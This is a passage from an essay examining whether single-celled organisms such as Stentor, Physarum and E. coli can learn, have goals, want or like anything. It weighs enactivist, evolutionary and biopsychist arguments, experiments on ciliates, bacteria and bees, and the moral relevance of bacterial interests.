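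A 1979 experiment by Todd Hennessey and colleagues did not have the problem of leftover food. They taught paramecia to avoid a vibration by pairing it with something unpleasant, and the cells remembered for up to 24 hours. Cells did not learn to avoid the vibration when the two events were randomly timed relative to each other. This comparison is better than Gelber's because it changes only the relation between the two events. The experiment is the best evidence of association in a ciliate that Gershman and colleagues describe, although other experiments with shocks or heat gave inconsistent results.

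There is also some evidence that amoebas can learn by association. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) trained cells to associate food with a direction in an electric field. Ben-Gurion University (2019) reports that the cells remembered the direction for up to 90 minutes. Reid knows of only one published claim of such learning in *Physarum*. Cells that had repeatedly found food in a cold place later moved toward the cold, but they may simply have become used to the cold.

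In 2026 Samuel Gershman's group at Harvard tried a new method with *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Few cells responded to the weak tap at first. Over about the first ten pairs, more began to contract at it, as though it had become a warning. After that the response declined.

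Association would produce the initial rise, but so could sensitisation, because a series of strong taps might make a cell more responsive to any tap. To separate these explanations, experimenters can give other cells the same taps without the one-second pairing, as Hennessey's group did with vibration. If those cells respond less to the weak tap than the paired cells do, the timing matters and the paired cells have learned a relation between the taps. Refractor does not report how unpaired cells behaved. The later decline is less of a problem for the association explanation, since cells that were habituating to the strong tap would also respond less and less to a weak tap that predicted it.

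### Learning from what one does

Even a cell that learns that a vibration predicts a shock need not want anything. It could respond to the vibration automatically, as Hershberger's chicks responded to the sight of a food cup. Operant conditioning, or learning from the outcomes of one's own acts, is more closely related to desire.

Ciliates try one thing after another. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming* notes that single cells often switch to a different behaviour when the first has failed. Switching alone isn't learning from outcomes, which would require the behaviour that worked to become more likely next time because it worked.

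Experiments from 1911 onward seemed to show that paramecia can learn. In a narrow tube, they took less and less time to turn round, and in 1940 J. W. French found that they also became faster at escaping from a wider tube by swimming down and out of the bottom. Touching the walls is presumably unpleasant for them, so they might have learned that swimming down brings relief.

In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tested this explanation with *Stentor* by placing the exit at the top of the tube in some trials. The cells still swam downward more and more often, although this now took them away from the exit. So the change did not depend on whether swimming down led to the exit. If the exit had always been at the bottom, the change would have looked like learning from success. Hershberger's chicks similarly kept running toward food in his runway even though this moved the food farther away.

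### The missing experiments

The table applies the earlier tests to these cells, except for Butlin's, which requires an action the organism has learned in order to get something, and Davidson's, which requires language.

| Test | *Stentor* and *Paramecium* | *Physarum* |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off (Shevlin) | Undecided, because these experiments did not vary a benefit against the irritant | Passes for food against light |
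| Ranking by expected value (Spurrett) | Undecided, because *Stentor*'s order of responses may come from simple thresholds | Undecided, because the pulses may be the choice and not its cause |
| Reward learning (Schroeder, Arpaly, Dretske) | Not shown; the best evidence is for learning that one event predicts another | Not shown; food may draw the cell in without any learning |
| Outcome value (Dickinson) | Not tested in these experiments | Not tested in these experiments |
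| Link between action and outcome (Dickinson) | Fails in the tube | Not tested in these experiments |
| Unity condition (Bennett) | Passes in part, with several movements but no new ones | Passes in part, with many routes to a balanced diet but one way of moving |

*Stentor* and *Physarum* are clearly more flexible than a swimming bacterium, and Loeb's tropisms don't explain all of their behaviour. The evidence still doesn't show that they desire anything, mainly because most experiments have tested whether cells choose and learn at all, and few have tested what a response is for.

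A useful experiment would reverse the effect of *S. roeseli*'s first response. A camera could trigger a squirt of beads only when a cell bends. A second cell would receive squirts at the same moments, whatever it was doing, to show the effect of the beads alone. If the first cell bends to avoid the beads, it should bend less than the second. If bending is just a reaction to beads, both cells should keep bending, even though this brings the first cell more beads.

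A devaluation test would be harder. An experimenter could pair one vibration with one kind of bacteria and a different vibration with another kind, until paramecia approached the source of either. She would then move the cells to fresh water, let them eat one of the two kinds along with something harmful, and later present each vibration without food. Cells that now approached only the signal for the safe bacteria would have combined two separate experiences, as the rats did when they stopped pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill. To fully match the rats, though, the cells would have to learn a different movement for each food, not just a different signal. That would first require finding a cell that passes the test Hinkle and Wood's cells failed.

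*Physarum* may be the wrong organism in which to look for associative learning. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suspect that many attempts to find such learning in a wide range of organisms have failed and gone unpublished, and they argue that a slime mould has little need for any learning beyond habituation. A hunting ciliate such as *S. roeseli* may have more to gain. It eats rotifers, which are animals with about a thousand cells and a nervous system, and it loses a good hunting ground whenever it lets go too soon.

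## Does every living thing have goals of its own?

Bacteria and slime moulds do poorly on tests of desire, which mostly concern how an organism behaves. But some philosophers and biologists think a cell has goals because it is alive, whether or not it can learn or choose.

### A cell that makes itself

The idea that every living thing has goals of its own is central to enactivism, an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and others developed from the 1990s on. It starts from the way cells produce themselves. A cell's membrane holds its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make the membrane's molecules. All these parts wear out, so the cell has to keep replacing them, using matter and energy from outside. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this self-production "autopoiesis".

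Ongaro and Ward (2017), in *An enactive account of placebo effects*, explain how enactivists derive a standard of success from self-production. As long as a cell keeps rebuilding itself, it stays distinct from its surroundings, and we can say it is doing well. If a bacterium dissolves into the molecules around it, it has failed. A rock has no comparable standard. It lasts because its minerals are hard to break apart, not because of anything it does, and if it splits in two, it hasn't failed at anything.

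Self-production also gives sugar a value for a bacterium that it doesn't have for a rock. Sucrose is food only for organisms that can break it down and use it to keep themselves going, so its chemistry alone doesn't make it food. It has no such value for some common laboratory strains of *E. coli*, which can't use it.

But self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell uses one unit of stored energy a minute and falls apart when it has none left. It is producing itself whether it has eight units or one, so by this standard it is doing equally well in both cases, even though with one unit it is a minute from death. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. The cell must also regulate its own state and its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help it stay alive. If two living cells each have eight units, the one that swims toward usable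 sugar is then doing better than the one that swims away. Adaptivity lets enactivists say that a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is aiming at the sugar.

### The candle flame

A candle flame shows why both requirements matter. It helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen. This draught also cools the rim of the candle, leaving a solid cup that holds the melted wax. The flame therefore helps to make the container for its fuel, but it didn't make the wick, and it burns the wick away instead of repairing it.

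A flame more clearly fails the test of adaptivity. It shrinks when oxygen runs low, and so uses less of it, but the shrinking is a direct effect of the shortage. When *E. coli* swims into poorer water, its receptors make it tumble sooner, while it still has plenty of energy. Unlike a flame, the cell has a separate mechanism that changes its behaviour before the shortage does harm.

A thermostat regulates temperature, but it does nothing to produce itself, and somebody else chose its setting. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can persist or return to some state, but only the cell's standard of success comes from its own organisation. They would call a self-maintaining system an agent only if it can also adjust its behaviour in anticipation of what may happen, and they report that researchers have not agreed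 on where agency begins.

It is also unclear whether the standard belongs to the cell or only to the biologist who studies it. Ongaro and Ward leave this open, and at least one of them doubts that the enactivist argument settles it. A bacterium will fall apart without energy, whatever anyone thinks of it. But a hurricane will likewise weaken over cold water, and few people would conclude that warm water is good for the hurricane. Enactivists can answer that the bacterium does something about its situation. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't quite show that survival is good *for* the bacterium, rather than just a result that its activity tends to produce. Most enactivists go further and make the separate claim that the bacterium has some simple form of awareness.

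### Lyon's implicit goals

Lyon defines cognition as acquiring, storing and using information, as is usual, but adds that organisms use that information to meet the goals that come with being alive. The most basic of these goals are survival, growth and reproduction.

Lyon defends applying this definition literally to bacteria by drawing a comparison with respiration. People presumably became interested in breathing because they die without it, but biologists followed the evidence instead of measuring every other organism against human breathing, and found that all cells share some of the same chemistry. Lyon thinks they should treat memory the same way. Researchers accept that memory in a sea slug can teach them about human memory, but few have asked whether bacteria can too, though she thinks bacteria store information by similar kinds of chemical signalling.

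She lists eight capacities that well-studied bacteria have in some form: sensing, valuing, behaving, remembering, learning, anticipating, combining signals and communicating. Four of her comparisons between broad and narrow meanings are especially relevant to wanting. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the broad meanings with the narrow ones.

| Capacity | Broad meaning | Narrow meaning |
|---|---|---|
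| Learning | Experience changes behaviour | Pavlov's kind of conditioning, or changing the rules that govern behaviour |
| Anticipation | Behaviour changes because one event usually follows another | Planning, or an expectation that the agent could be aware of |
| Error | Detecting an error and correcting behaviour | Judging value by experience, motive or convention |
| Motivation | Striving whose goals are implicit in the conditions of life | Pursuing a goal that is explicit to the agent |

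An implicit goal is one a biologist can work out from what the organism needs. A cell without energy dies, so getting energy is one of its goals, even if nothing in the cell represents energy. An explicit goal is one the agent has in mind in some way. A person digesting her lunch is meeting an implicit goal, while her plan to buy milk afterwards is an explicit one.

The comparison with respiration is a good answer to the objection that bacteria can't remember because they have no brain. It gives less support to the idea that they have explicit goals. Biologists found the chemistry of respiration in cells without lungs, but nobody has found anything in bacteria that functions as a plan. The two columns also don't separate microbes neatly from people, since Lyon puts Pavlovian conditioning in the human column and *Paramecium* may be capable of it.

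### Levin and Dennett's continuum

In *Cognition all the way down*, an Aeon essay, Levin and Dennett (2020) reject the idea of a sharp division between people, who have real goals, and everything else, which only behaves as if it had them. They think caution about purpose has put biologists in a "straitjacket", much as behaviourism once stopped psychologists from studying hopes and plans. They accept that an agent may lack consciousness, understanding and even a mind, but they say it must be able to use information to perform tasks, beginning with keeping itself going.

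Levin and Dennett think agency comes in degrees, which depend on the scale of an agent's goals. A single cell has little memory or foresight, and its goals don't extend much beyond itself, such as keeping its internal chemistry steady. Cells can combine into tissues, organs and animals that pursue larger goals, so in their view a person is an agent made of smaller agents.

In an interview with Challenger (2023), also titled *Cognition all the way down*, Dennett says that some very simple mechanisms can make mistakes, though a stone can't. If an experimenter can trick a system into doing the wrong thing, the system must be using information, and the trick helps show what that information is.

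Levin's main evidence comes from tissues. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move. His group produced tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places, such as nostrils on the back of the head. The tadpoles still became largely normal frogs, because the organs took routes they never normally take. The organs therefore don't follow a fixed set of movements. Levin also infers that the cells represent the final face, but recovering from disturbance isn't enough to show that.

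His experiments on flatworms called planarians are better evidence. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece grows new ones. In Challenger's interview, Levin describes how his group used drugs to change a pattern of voltages across the worm's cells. The treated worm still had one head and looked normal, but when the researchers cut it, the middle piece grew two heads. When they later cut the two-headed worms, the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had changed their genes.

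The worm's voltage pattern seems to work like the dial on a thermostat, whereas it was unclear what could play that part in a tadpole. The pattern corresponded to a shape the worm didn't yet have, and changing the pattern changed the shape the tissue grew into. Anyone who thinks a dial represents 20 °C therefore has little reason to deny that the pattern represents two heads. A sceptic could say the pattern is only a switch, which causes two heads without representing them, but a dial is a very simple device too.

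The planarians therefore support the claim that something can store a goal without a brain. However, Levin stresses that the pattern belongs to a large network and that no single cell has it, so the experiment doesn't show that each body cell has a goal. It also gives no sign that the tissue wants two heads. To show that it did, a piece of worm would have to do more than grow toward the stored shape, for example by changing what it grows after finding that a second head is a disadvantage.

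In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) suggest looking for cognition in how efficiently living systems, from single cells up, search through a huge number of possibilities. That could make the continuum easier to test. But a researcher has to know what counts as success before measuring a search's efficiency, so the measure can't settle what a cell's goal is.

### Agents that don't think

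The philosopher Fermín Fulda considers bacteria agents, but not cognitive ones. He thinks people feel forced to choose between treating bacteria as automata and giving them full-blown minds because they assume that every agent must think. In his view, an organism can be an agent just by responding suitably to what its surroundings offer. Bacteria adapt too well to count as mere machines, but they don't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers do.

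A person who wants coffee shows what Fulda means by "open-ended". Almost any fact could affect what she ought to do. The café may be closed, the owner may be her ex-husband, or her doctor may have told her to avoid caffeine. She can also ask whether she should want coffee at all. A bacterium can combine several signals, but nothing suggests that it could consider an unlimited range of facts or question what it is doing.

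In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda explains goals by what an organism would have done in other circumstances. A cheetah that turns left to chase a gazelle would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. Catching the gazelle requires one movement and not another, so a movement can be right or wrong for that goal. Fulda finds a similar pattern when an amoeba hunts a paramecium, although the amoeba moves by different means. A guided missile shows the pattern too, but Fulda doesn't call it an agent because a designer gave it its goal.

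Fulda applies this idea too widely. One of his examples is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids settles into a shape with low energy. A marble settles in a bowl in much the same way, so if protein folding counts as agency, calling a bacterium an agent tells us little about it. Fulda could exclude protein folding by using his own proposal that biologists identify agents by their behaviour and then explain this behaviour by the way organisms produce and maintain their own parts. A protein doesn't produce itself, so it could be part of an agent without being one.

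Fulda and Lyon disagree less than they seem to. Lyon calls bacteria cognitive because they use information, while Fulda says they aren't because they don't respond to reasons. Neither position implies that bacteria have desires.

### The case for selection alone

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*) that biologists don't need this kind of agency. Organisms tend to behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce because ancestors that behaved this way left more descendants. DiFrisco and Gawne think that goal-directedness is nothing more than this, except in animals with complex nervous systems. If agency is something more, its defenders should be able to show that it leads to goals or predictions that selection doesn't already provide.

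Some organisms behave in ways that are hard to explain if goals come from self-maintenance. Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed from the gut and die soon afterward. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. The mating is a poor way for a male to maintain himself, but it may help him leave offspring. Similarly, many of the *E. coli* cells that release the toxin colicin burst in the process, which kills them but can help their relatives. An enactivist could reply that self-maintenance explains only why anything matters to an organism, not everything it pursues. Something else would then have to explain its other goals, and selection is the obvious candidate.

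DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that an organism's behaviour fits too many goals. Animals reliably die, by many different routes, but death isn't their goal. A goal can't explain anything unless it is connected to something besides the behaviour itself. They think investigators can make this connection either through selection or, only in the case of people, by asking them what they want.

Claims about an organism's goals need independent evidence, and behavior can provide it even when the organism can't tell us what it wants. Rats press a lever less after its pellets have made them ill, which is good evidence that they were pressing for the pellets. Natural selection also leaves some ambiguity about what an organism's goal is. A frog's ancestors benefited from catching flies, getting nutrition and getting certain proteins all at once, so the fact that snapping at flies was selected for doesn't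 settle which of these is the frog's goal.

DiFrisco and Gawne's best-known criticism is of the idea that having goals is a continuum from bacteria to people. Flight in birds evolved gradually, but it isn't useful to say that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could also fly, only to a lesser degree, because that redescribes the ancestors without explaining how flight evolved. DiFrisco and Gawne think it is equally unhelpful to say that bacteria have goals to a lesser degree than people do.

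The example of flight is a good reply to anyone who argues that every living thing must have goals because evolution is gradual. A trait can appear gradually and still be completely absent before that. But the example doesn't show that goals began late. Some traits, such as body size, exist in every living thing, and we have to study bacteria to find out whether goals are more like size or like flight.

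DiFrisco and Gawne also go too far when they equate goal-directedness with adaptation. A fox's fur and its hunting are both adaptations, but only the hunting is directed at a goal. Selection explains why the fox has both, but to explain how they differ, we have to describe what happens in the fox.

### Ball's reply

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error because they treat agency as a rival explanation to natural selection, when it is one of the things biologists have to explain. Photosynthesis also evolved by natural selection and consists of chemical reactions, but nobody concludes that it isn't real. Selection gave animals eyes, but biologists still have to study optics to understand how eyes work.

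Ball adds that adaptation alone doesn't predict how a particular hunt will go. A hungry fox may chase a hare, stay with its cubs or decide that the chase isn't worth the effort, and a biologist can call any of these adaptive afterwards. The warning is fair, but Ball is wrong to conclude that adaptation predicts nothing. It predicted, for example, in which species worker bees, wasps and ants would do most to stop one another from reproducing. The concept of agency doesn't yet predict the details of a hunt either, such as which way the hare will turn.

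Ball argues that bacteria have goals, but he doesn't argue that they want anything. He concedes that nobody can currently justify the claim that all organisms make choices based on desires.

### The virus

Ball's case is weakest when he discusses a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. DiFrisco and Gawne use a phage and a bacterium in a version of Heider and Simmel's film to show how readily people see purpose in movement. Ball answers that the phage is pursuing the bacterium as a fox pursues a hare, only with much simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But a phage has no motor and no supply of energy. It drifts as molecules knock into it, and if it happens to hit a suitable bacterium, the fibres on its tail stick to the surface. Nothing steers it there, so it isn't pursuing the bacterium.

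Once their DNA is inside a cell, some phages can either multiply at once and burst the cell, or insert their DNA into its chromosome and wait. In at least one well-studied phage, waiting becomes more likely when several phages infect the same cell, which is often a sign that uninfected cells are becoming scarce. This looks like a choice that suits the circumstances, and natural selection presumably shaped it.

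A virus has goals in the same sense as a bacterium if goals come from selection, but it has none if they come from self-production, because the infected cell provides the energy and machinery that make new viruses. The first living cells would have been the opposite case, since they must have maintained themselves to some extent before selection had much time to shape how they did it. The difference between the two accounts is easy to overlook because they usually agree about organisms alive today, which maintain themselves and have also been shaped by selection.

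### The dispute in 2026

In Ball's essay *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the biologist Sonia Sultan says that DiFrisco and Gawne, who criticised her work, misunderstood it. She uses "agency" to mean the physical ways in which organisms regulate themselves in response to their conditions, without conscious desire or intention, and she thinks biologists can test how widespread it is. DiFrisco answers that saying an organism decides is just shorthand for a mechanism. Okasha suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for flexible behaviour, which biologists have always known about.

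Ball argues that a hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, and that it didn't have this goal until the fox appeared. He is probably right that the hare is trying to escape. But even if the goal was new, that doesn't show that the hare devised it, because the hare was already disposed to run if a fox appeared. Similarly, a smoke alarm doesn't invent the goal of warning people when it detects smoke.

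Ball also argues that agency already has a place in evolutionary theory. If some animals start to eat a new plant, selection may then favour teeth or enzymes that suit it, so a change in behaviour can precede a genetic one. This does happen, but biologists can study it without deciding whether the animals are agents in any deeper sense. Quanta Magazine acknowledges that nobody yet has a proper theory of agency. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter think researchers need one, and Potter would start by finding ways to measure the different dimensions of agency.

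### The stem cell that dies

DiFrisco and Gawne ask whether a stem cell's goal is to turn into a specialised cell. If it dies instead, was dying its goal? Some cells do kill themselves. When a stem cell's DNA is badly damaged, the cell may activate enzymes that take it apart in an orderly way. This protects the body from the faulty cells that the damaged one might otherwise have produced.

If every living cell has the goal of keeping itself going, a cell that dies when signalled to has failed completely, and a cancer cell that ignores those signals has succeeded. If the goal belongs to the body, the dying cell has succeeded and the cancer cell has failed. Enactivists could say that only the whole animal has goals, but a body cell maintains its own membrane and enzymes much as a bacterium does. Levin and Dennett can say that the cell has a small goal and the body has a larger one. This describes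 the conflict well but leaves open which goal the dying cell was pursuing.

Experiments can answer part of the question. Feeding a cell may save it if it is dying from lack of food, while a drug that blocks the enzymes involved may save it if it is taking itself apart. But some cells switch to a second way of dying when the first is blocked, probably as a defence against viruses that block the first to keep their host alive. Reaching the same end by different routes is one of the usual behavioural signs of a goal, so by that test such a cell is aiming at its own death. It makes more sense to say that this behaviour evolved because it protected the body. In this case DiFrisco and Gawne are right that we need selection to understand what the behaviour is for.

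### Does having a good amount to wanting it?

Someone who thinks all living things have goals could accept these complications and still say that most cells, most of the time, have a good of their own. That seems reasonable, since usable sugar helps a bacterium survive, acid can kill it, and it acts in ways that make it more likely to get sugar and less likely to encounter acid. But it doesn't follow that the bacterium wants sugar, because even in people, needing something is different from wanting it.

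A person's body keeps the calcium in her blood within narrow limits and takes more from her bones if she doesn't eat enough. Calcium is good for her, and her body actively regulates it, so it meets both of the enactivists' conditions. But she need not want calcium, and may never have heard of it. People can also want something other than what they lack. Many people who are short of iron crave ice, which contains almost no iron, so we would predict the wrong craving if we knew only what their bodies needed.

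Saying that someone wants ice describes a state that makes them go to the freezer, while saying that they need iron describes what would happen to them without it. The argument from self-maintenance is about needs, so it can show that a bacterium is better off with sugar, but not that anything inside the bacterium is a desire for sugar. The argument could establish a want only in David Hunter's sense, in which to want something is to lack it and need it.

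## Can a cell like anything, and would its likes or wants matter morally?

Nearly all experiments on bacteria and other single cells measure what a cell approaches or avoids. That can be evidence of wanting but is poor evidence of liking, which is the positive reaction to something once it has arrived. Researchers could separate the two in rats that lacked dopamine by measuring both their pursuit of food and their reaction to its taste, but in a bacterium there may be only pursuit to measure.

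### What would liking be in a cell?

*E. coli* alternates between runs and tumbles, and *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* suggests that pleasure might conceivably accompany steady swimming and pain might accompany tumbling. But long runs are how the cell approaches food, so this suggestion renames the approach instead of identifying a reaction to the food. Methylation also returns tumbling to its normal rate when the chemical concentration is steady, so a cell in rich broth would be in pain about as often as a cell in poor broth. The mutant that swam without tumbling because it couldn't respond to chemicals would have felt constant pleasure.

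*E. coli* swims toward fucose, which it can't use, so a cell can be attracted to something that doesn't benefit it. Even if that attraction is called wanting, the energy a cell gets from food isn't enough to show liking, because a rat's body also gets energy from sugar, and nobody counts that as the rat's liking it. In energy taxis, the cell responds to how much energy it is producing, which is more like an evaluation of what it has obtained. But the response is a change in swimming, so the experimenter is still measuring approach.

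Larger cells are better candidates for liking. *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* (Tomasik, 2017) quotes the biologist Dennis Bray's description of *Stentor*, which whirls particles into its mouth, swallows the edible ones and ejects the rest. An anchored *Stentor* stays in place while it feeds, so ejecting a particle is a reaction to something that has already arrived, a little like a rat's gape at quinine.

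Rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain also gape, which is why Berridge and Robinson checked whether illness could change the reaction. A biologist could test *Stentor* the same way by feeding it one kind of alga along with a mild poison. If it later ejected that alga even without the poison, but still swallowed other kinds, its reaction would depend on how that food had affected it before. She could then look for a drug that changed how readily the cell swallowed food but not how vigorously it beat its cilia to bring food in. If she found one, *Stentor* would have something like "liking" in the sense that Berridge and Robinson put in quotation marks, which need not involve any feeling.

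### Valence in bacteria

*Valuing what happens* (Lyon and Kuchling, 2021) is about valence, the positive or negative value of a stimulus. Psychologists treat valence and arousal as the two halves of the basic ingredient of emotion. Lyon and Kuchling think biologists can investigate valence in any organism, because an organism that couldn't tell advantage from harm would soon die. They also sketch a route toward a computer model of valence. They complain that research on emotion has ignored the simplest animals and everything without a nervous system. They are more cautious about feeling, and their subtitle puts "potentially" in brackets before "affect".

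The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* shows that the same conditions can affect two cells very differently. When it starves, it can turn into a tough spore. This takes about eight hours and becomes irreversible partway through, and many cells in the population die in the process. In an experiment that Lyon described in an earlier paper, researchers grew the bacteria in either rich or poorer broth, at five densities. They then brought all the populations to the same density, moved them into the same starvation medium and measured them every 15 minutes for 24 hours.

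Cells from the poorer broth grew quickly and soon began to make an enzyme that breaks down food. They kept growing even as they switched on the machinery for making spores. Cells from the rich broth didn't grow, and they took many hours to start making the enzyme or spores. Lyon concludes from cases like this that the valence of a signal depends on context, including the cell's past.

The experiment shows that the cells' history matters, but perhaps only because cells from poorer broth already contained more of the proteins they needed, as *E. coli* did after its first shortage of phosphate. Lyon also says that valence in bacteria is implicit in the processes that control swimming or spore formation. If so, "starvation is bad for this cell" summarises what starvation does to the cell and how the cell responds. A rat's liking for sugar, by contrast, is an additional state that researchers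 can raise or lower without changing the sugar.

The psychologist Eliza Bliss-Moreau has argued that bacteria may have rudimentary affect, because they move toward food and away from acid. Viola (2017), in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, objects that psychologists use "valence" and "arousal" to describe felt experience, and that researchers validated these concepts largely by asking people how they felt. Joseph LeDoux, whom Bliss-Moreau cites, thinks animals have inherited "survival circuits" from mechanisms like those in bacteria, but he warns against inferring feelings from these circuits.

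### From value to feeling

Evan Thompson, who helped develop enactivism, considers two views in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022). "Biopsychism", which Ernst Haeckel named in 1892, holds that all living things feel, while "zoopsychism" holds that only animals do. Thompson sets out the enactivist argument for biopsychism roughly as follows. A living cell maintains itself and regulates its dealings with its surroundings, so it responds to things as good or bad for it. To respond this way, it must be drawn to some things and repelled by others, which involves feeling. Therefore every living cell feels.

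Thompson accepts the first step but finds a gap in the second. Responding to what is good for you doesn't by definition mean that it feels good, and biologists seem able to explain bacterial behaviour without mentioning feelings. The argument may also apply too widely. An immune system or an ant colony arguably maintains and regulates itself too, but people don't usually think of either as a single subject that feels.

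Enactivists have not always addressed this gap. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, Francisco Varela said that an amoeba is sentient in the sense that it distinguishes "what it likes and what it doesn't like", but he denied that it is conscious of pleasure or pain. Thompson points out that this leaves it unclear whether the amoeba feels anything.

Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, suggests that valence and consciousness may be separate traits. Natural selection could have favoured valence because it guides behaviour, and consciousness could have arisen in some animals as a by-product. If so, even conclusive evidence of valence in a bacterium would not show whether it was conscious.

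The case for limiting feeling to animals has gaps too. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that any animal capable of "unlimited associative learning" is conscious. Such an animal can learn about new combinations of sights, smells and sounds, link them in long chains, and revise their value later. They find this ability in most vertebrates and in some octopuses and insects, but not in nematodes or sea slugs. Thompson notes that they treat this ability only as a sign of consciousness, so its absence doesn't show that bacteria lack feelings. We would also need to know which organisms are conscious before we could check that the sign is reliable.

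Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that bacteria have minimal cognition, which raises the question of why they don't also have minimal sentience. He called this the biggest recurring uncertainty in writing his 2020 book *Metazoa*. He decided against bacterial sentience because neither the behaviour of bacteria nor the mechanisms behind it seemed to him to involve feeling. Thompson replies that this is only an impression, and that he has no trouble seeing feeling in films of bacteria. The biologist Lynn Margulis changed how Thompson saw bacteria by showing him her films of them.

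Neither impression should count for much, because people readily see intentions even in moving triangles. Thompson concludes that neither view is established, but that doesn't make them equally likely. A patient under general anaesthetic usually feels nothing, though nearly all of her cells are alive and regulating themselves. So living cells are not enough to make the patient herself feel, and something about how her brain is working makes the difference. A biopsychist can say that each of her cells still has its own feelings, but she could never report them, and the claim is very hard to test.

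### The claim that every cell is sentient

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška hold roughly this view. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues defend the "cellular basis of consciousness", according to which "all, but only, living organisms are conscious". They think that cells in a human body keep their own sentience while contributing to the person's. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea by hearing every wave, though we can't pick out any one of them.

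One of their arguments is that bacteria do too many clever things for unfeeling mechanisms to explain. If learning, sensing and cooperation were all mindless, each would have had to evolve separately, which they consider improbable. But the mechanisms behind these abilities would have had to evolve even if bacteria were sentient. *E. coli* needs receptors to detect aspartate and methylation to remember it, whether or not it feels anything. Many of the mechanisms also share parts, so they didn't each have to evolve from scratch.

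They also ask how consciousness could have appeared in, say, the first birds if the birds' ancestors had none. That is a fair question for anyone who thinks consciousness began suddenly in a complicated animal, but they have to explain how it began in the first cell when the chemicals before it had none. They admit this and suggest that membranes, receptors and the cell's internal skeleton were together responsible, but this doesn't explain why those structures would produce a feeling.

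Reber and colleagues' third argument is that plants respond to anaesthetics and make some of their own when damaged. They ask why plants would do so if they felt no pain. Thompson cites the reply that anaesthetics have many different effects on living cells, so a response to them is not good evidence of sentience. A substance can affect an organism even if the organism never evolved a way to detect it. Cyanide stops people's cells from using oxygen, but the cells' oxygen-using machinery didn't evolve to respond to cyanide.

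In *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, Woodruff responds that genes and proteins already explain bacterial chemotaxis, so sentience adds nothing to the explanation. He also finds no genetic continuity between sensing in bacteria and sensing in animals with nervous systems. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) conclude that the theory lacks empirical evidence.

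Woodruff's first point needs some care. A complete account of a rat's neurons might also explain its licking without mentioning pleasure, but that wouldn't show that the rat feels nothing. We have other reasons to think rats feel things, such as their similarity to people, who can tell us what they feel. With bacteria, behaviour was the main evidence of feeling, so explaining it without feeling removes most of the reason to think they feel anything.

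Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Reber and colleagues deliberately use words such as "sentience" and "cognition" as loose synonyms, which makes it easy to slip from good evidence that bacteria process information to the claim that they feel. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, also calls bacteria minimally sentient, but she means that they respond differently to good and bad conditions, and she says they have no subjective experience. Reber and his critics could all accept her description of what bacteria do.

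### Do insects like anything?

Insects have brains, and researchers can give them more demanding tests. In 2016 Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka taught bumblebees that one colour meant sugar water and another meant plain water, and then showed them a colour in between. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of strong sugar water went to the in-between colour sooner than other bees. They also recovered faster from a simulated spider attack. A drug that blocks dopamine removed the effect.

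The drop of sugar changed how the bees responded to an uncertain signal and to a danger, both unrelated to the sugar. This resembles a good mood in people. But in rats, dopamine seems to matter more for wanting than for liking, so the sugar may have made the bees more eager without pleasing them.

In 2022 Samadi Galpayage Dona, Cwyn Solvi and colleagues reported that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls, though this brought them no food. One bee did it 117 times. Bees also came to prefer the colour of the chamber where they had found balls. Rolling balls was apparently rewarding in itself, but some people with an addiction keep pursuing things they don't enjoy.

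A fruit fly extends its mouthparts when its feet touch sugar, which may be the nearest equivalent to the reactions measured in the taste reactivity test. Extending them is also the first step in eating, so the response mixes wanting with liking. Unlike a rat's reactions to sugar, the response also depends on dopamine, which makes a hungry fly's sugar-detecting cells more sensitive.

*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* argues that feelings can't accompany every choice, because many choices are automatic. Feelings are more likely when an animal learns from its choices and uses what it has learned in complicated situations. Bumblebees that put up with heat to get sugar they remember fit this description better than bacteria do. The evidence that insects like things is therefore suggestive, and considerably better than the evidence for cells, but it doesn't yet separate liking from wanting as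 clearly as the experiments on rats do.

### Feelings, desires and a good of one's own

Philosophers disagree about whether pouring bleach on the bacteria in a sink does anything bad to them, because they disagree about what gives a being interests that matter in their own right.

Many philosophers, including Peter Singer, think that only beings that can feel have such interests. Mikhalevich notes that people widely regard consciousness as the dividing line. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* likewise holds that the value of life lies mostly in its joys and other good experiences, and that pain is bad in itself, not because some further process judges it to be bad. On this view, valence without feeling would not be enough, so the bleach matters to the bacteria only if they feel something.

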